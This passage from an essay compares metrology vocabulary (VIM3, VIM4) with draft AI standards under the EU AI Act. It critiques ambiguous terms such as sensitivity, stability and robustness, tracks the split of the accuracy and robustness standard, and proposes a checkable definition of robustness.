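|---|---|---|
| VIM3 | How much an instrument's reading changes for a given change in the quantity measured | Usually high |
| GUM (as "sensitivity coefficient") | How much a result changes when one input changes by one unit | Depends on the input |
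| Medical testing and classification | Share of real cases that the test finds (recall) | High |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 draft, first meaning | Ability to keep outputs within certain limits when the input varies | High |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 draft, second meaning | Variation in the model's confidence when the input varies | Usually low |

The draft defines "sensitivity" in one sentence, with two meanings joined by "or". The first is an ability and the second is a variation, so the entry has two parent concepts, and a good system scores high on the first and usually low on the second. If the supplier of the cautious melanoma program reports "high sensitivity", a doctor will understand that it finds most melanomas, but a tester who has read the draft could conclude that its confidence swings when the lighting changes.

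"Stability" causes a misunderstanding that is harder to notice. In VIM3, an instrument is stable if its properties stay constant over time, whereas stability in the draft is about changes to the input. The automated judges that marked Portuguese essays could have passed the draft's test if changes of font had not affected their marks, but they would still have failed VIM3's because every new version shifted the average mark.

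Adding a few words to the terms solves most of this. "Stability over time" and "stability under rewording" are hard to confuse, and a report can use "recall" for the share of melanomas found. The VIM likewise recommends the full term "metrological traceability". The AI standards could recommend such longer terms without changing any concepts.

### Comments, replies and votes

Another of Mari's criteria, also called stability, is that editors should change an existing definition only for a compelling reason. This is harder to apply to a first edition than to a fourth, but how a committee handles objections gives some idea of how good its reasons are.

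When the VIM's editors released a draft of the third edition in 2004, they received more than 700 comments. According to Mari, each got a reply marking it as accepted, covered, noted or rejected. The votes in 2006 brought more than 100 further comments. The second draft of VIM4 drew over 750, and JCGM records that the working group spent a considerable part of 2025 on them in online meetings. Outsiders can read many of the replies, including the one to IUPAC's complaint about accuracy.

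The VIM4 draft also has an annex that lists and justifies every change the editors consider significant. The annex fills about 15 of the roughly 75 pages in the ISO/IEC version. A laboratory that used "accuracy" in a contract under VIM3 will be able to look up what changed and why.

The ISO ballot on that draft closed on 14 July 2026, and the JCGM gave its own eight members six months to vote. The result had apparently not been announced publicly by early December. The JCGM next meets on 22 January 2027.

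European AI standards move faster because a law depends on them. Once the EU cites a *harmonised standard* in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the matching requirements of the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes exceptional measures from October 2025, meant to have the key standards ready by the end of 2026. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. A draft approved in its *enquiry*, the public consultation in which national members also vote, could then skip the final vote. Comments from the enquiry would be left for the next version.

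The VIM's editors are also postponing technical comments, but they had already circulated two drafts and answered the objections. In the Europeans' favour, their committee has promised to start on the next version immediately after publication, while the next VIM may be a decade or two away.

National members can still vote a draft down. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft on quality management failed its enquiry in January 2026 and attracted 1,288 comments. By February its editor had proposed responses to all of them. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, the Commission announced on 19 October that the Official Journal had cited the finished standard. The standard therefore went from a failed vote to legal effect in about nine months. The VIM's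 editors needed about two years to answer just over half as many comments.

Such speed can cause mistakes. In the draft on logging, the page headers give the wrong standard number, and a cross-reference that should point to "AI system" points to "biometric probe". Somebody will probably correct these before publication, but mistakes in definitions are harder to notice.

Outsiders also have less chance to notice either. ETUC points out that all ongoing standards projects are subject to confidentiality requirements, so most people see a draft only when it reaches the enquiry stage. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more open.

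### What happened to "Accuracy and robustness"

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, among other things. The two bodies planned to cover these five in one framework, the draft European standard prEN 18229. They had trouble finding specialists in accuracy and robustness. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21*, an undated appeal on a website for standards experts, was "urgently looking" for them.

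By autumn 2025 the framework had two parts, Part 1 on logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 on accuracy and robustness. Part 2 seemed nearly ready for its enquiry. The working group dealt with the last requests for changes on 28 and 30 January 2026, and in February ETUC expected the final version to go to the Commission around when the newsletter came out.

The committee then reorganised the framework. The Part 1 that went to enquiry in May covered only logging. In July Portail Qualité listed Part 2 as transparency and Part 3 as human oversight, with no part for accuracy or robustness. Accuracy and robustness returned as separate new projects on 4 August, the starting date that DIN, the German standards institute, gives for both Part 4, on accuracy (*AI trustworthiness framework*), and Part 5, on robustness.

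An entry from DIN still lists Part 2 under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", although the abstract describes a standard on transparency, so someone who orders it for its title will get the wrong document.

None of these entries explains the split. Each of the five parts now matches one of the Commission's five requests, so the committee most likely wanted to finish the easier parts without waiting for the harder ones. The shortage of experts fits this explanation. Another possible reason is that the Commission, which reviews these drafts before their enquiry, was not satisfied with the joint text.

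Dividing the subject this way could easily lead to inconsistent measures if different people write Parts 4 and 5. Robustness is about maintaining performance, and that performance is often accuracy, so Part 5 will need a measure that Part 4 should define. The committee could prevent the inconsistency by having Part 5 refer to Part 4 for every measure of performance.

The drafters also have little time, because Article 15 will apply to the first group of high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, about 16 months after the two projects began. For Part 1, CEN has allowed a year between the start of the enquiry and publication. At that pace, the enquiries on Parts 4 and 5 would have to start by early December 2026 for the standards to be ready. The quality management standard went faster, and the drafters can reuse the text of the old Part 2, so they may still finish in time.

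### Does a general standard need vague definitions?

Drafters can reasonably defend broad definitions. According to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the part on accuracy is "not specific to any particular sector". It has to work for a program that screens job applicants and for one that looks for melanomas, and no single list of perturbations or metrics would suit both. In its request to the standards bodies, the European Commission describes such standards as "technology-neutral and performance-based". On this view, a general standard should explain the concept and leave the choice of measurands to specialists in each field.

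The VIM is even more general, since its definition of "measurand" applies equally to the mass of a parcel and the concentration of a hormone. It manages this by requiring the user to specify the quantity. The draft's definition of stability works the same way, because "specified perturbations" could be typing errors for a chatbot or fog for a car. "Under any circumstances" is no broader in practice, and it gives the user nothing to specify. A definition of robustness could be just as general and still be checkable:

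> **robustness**: ability of an AI system to keep a stated measure of performance within a stated margin of its value under reference conditions when specified conditions change

For the shop's assistant, the measure is the share of requests handled correctly, the margin is 7 percentage points, the reference conditions are the requests as customers wrote them, and the specified change is rewording. For a program that labels photographs, the specified change might be a rotation of up to 5 degrees. If a supplier leaves out any of these four items, the auditor can ask for that item specifically.

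Engineers might object that this leaves out surprises, since they often call a system robust because it copes with conditions nobody specified. Mari's criterion of fitting actual usage supports their objection. But any test of how a system handles surprises still uses particular conditions. An independent tester can choose them without telling the developer and specify them afterwards in the report. "Under any circumstances" could stay in a note as the general aim.

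The Commission's phrase "performance-based" also supports this kind of definition. A performance-based rule for fire doors might require a door to hold back a standard fire for 30 minutes and leave the choice of material to the manufacturer. The rule can be neutral about technology because it specifies the result exactly. Without the 30 minutes and the standard fire, it would only require doors to resist fire well.

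The other half of the defence is that more specialised standards will supply the measurands. This is partly happening for accuracy. CEN-CENELEC's *Evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems* (2026) covers programs that interpret images, and ISO/IEC 23282 will do the same for language. According to ETUC, it defines evaluation methods and gives guidance on selecting and interpreting them. Members were also voting until late April 2026 on a project for assessing "functional correctness", which will need to define what counts as a correct result.

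The standards are weaker on robustness. The 24029-3 draft has useful methods, but it leaves the perturbations and thresholds to the organisation, which may well be the supplier. If the law requires an "appropriate" level, the general standard leaves the quantity to the specialised one, and the specialised one leaves the limit to the supplier, then the supplier decides what its own system must achieve. So the defence holds only if somebody independent eventually makes these choices, and for robustness it isn't clear who that will be.

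ISO/IEC 22989 is written for a wide audience that includes people outside the field, and a loose definition does little harm in an introduction to AI. Loose definitions cause problems when other standards adopt them as part of their requirements, as the 24029-3 draft does by making ISO/IEC 22989 a normative reference. An overview of terms across the European standards is forthcoming, but StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes it as purely informative, so it could point out conflicting definitions but not settle them.

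### Where the VIM is a poor model

AI committees would do well to copy the VIM's open slots, written replies and annex of reasons. They should be more careful about copying the rest, starting with its pace. Its first three editions were 9 and then 15 years apart, and the fourth will come at least 18 years after the third. Large language models did not exist when VIM3 came out. A European standard currently takes six years on average, which the Commission already considers too long, and The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports a plan to cut this to four.

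Money is part of the problem. At the JCGM's January 2026 meeting, the head of Working Group 1 warned that staff at national metrology institutes increasingly have to justify the time they spend on these documents.

Slow revision has some advantages for general terms, because a contract that uses "accuracy" should mean the same thing in ten years. It suits lists of perturbations and metrics much less. An AI vocabulary could therefore keep its core definitions for a long time and put such details in annexes that the committee updates every year or two.

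The VIM's editors also decide by consensus, which in standards work means that no important group keeps up its opposition on a substantial point. This protects minorities, but it favours old wording and wording broad enough for everybody to accept. Consensus kept the old definition of measurement uncertainty in the VIM4 draft, despite the webinar poll. The new definition of accuracy was included partly because it is compatible with both sides of an argument that it doesn't settle. A larger committee will probably also favour broad wording, and the European committee on AI had 195 eligible participants in 2025, compared with 19 members in the VIM's working group.

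The VIM's own entries don't pass all nine tests either. The VIM4 draft no longer relies on the undefined word "magnitude", but according to its introduction, "quantity" still covers two concepts, such as length in general and the length of one particular rod. The editors chose to explain the difference in notes instead of giving each concept its own term. "Robustness" has the same ambiguity, since it can mean the general property or one system's measured resistance to typing errors.

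Metrologists seem to think that AI needs more than the VIM. At Working Group 1's workshop in November 2025, four experts from national metrology institutes gave presentations, and a round-table discussion followed. Besides a shared terminology, the participants stressed the value of metrological principles for the quality of AI data and results, and the relevance of uncertainty when AI systems classify things.

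The workshop came too late for VIM4, because the JCGM closed the draft to technical changes two months later. At the VIM's recent pace, shared AI terms might not appear until the 2040s if they had to wait for VIM5. ISO and the IEC could act sooner, since they belong to the JCGM and run the committee responsible for ISO/IEC 22989. The IEC's Electropedia already contains most of the VIM, and ISO/IEC 22989 refers readers to it. Without changing any definitions, editors could begin by linking the entries for "sensitivity", "stability" and "reliability" to the entries for the same terms in other fields and adding a sentence on how they differ.
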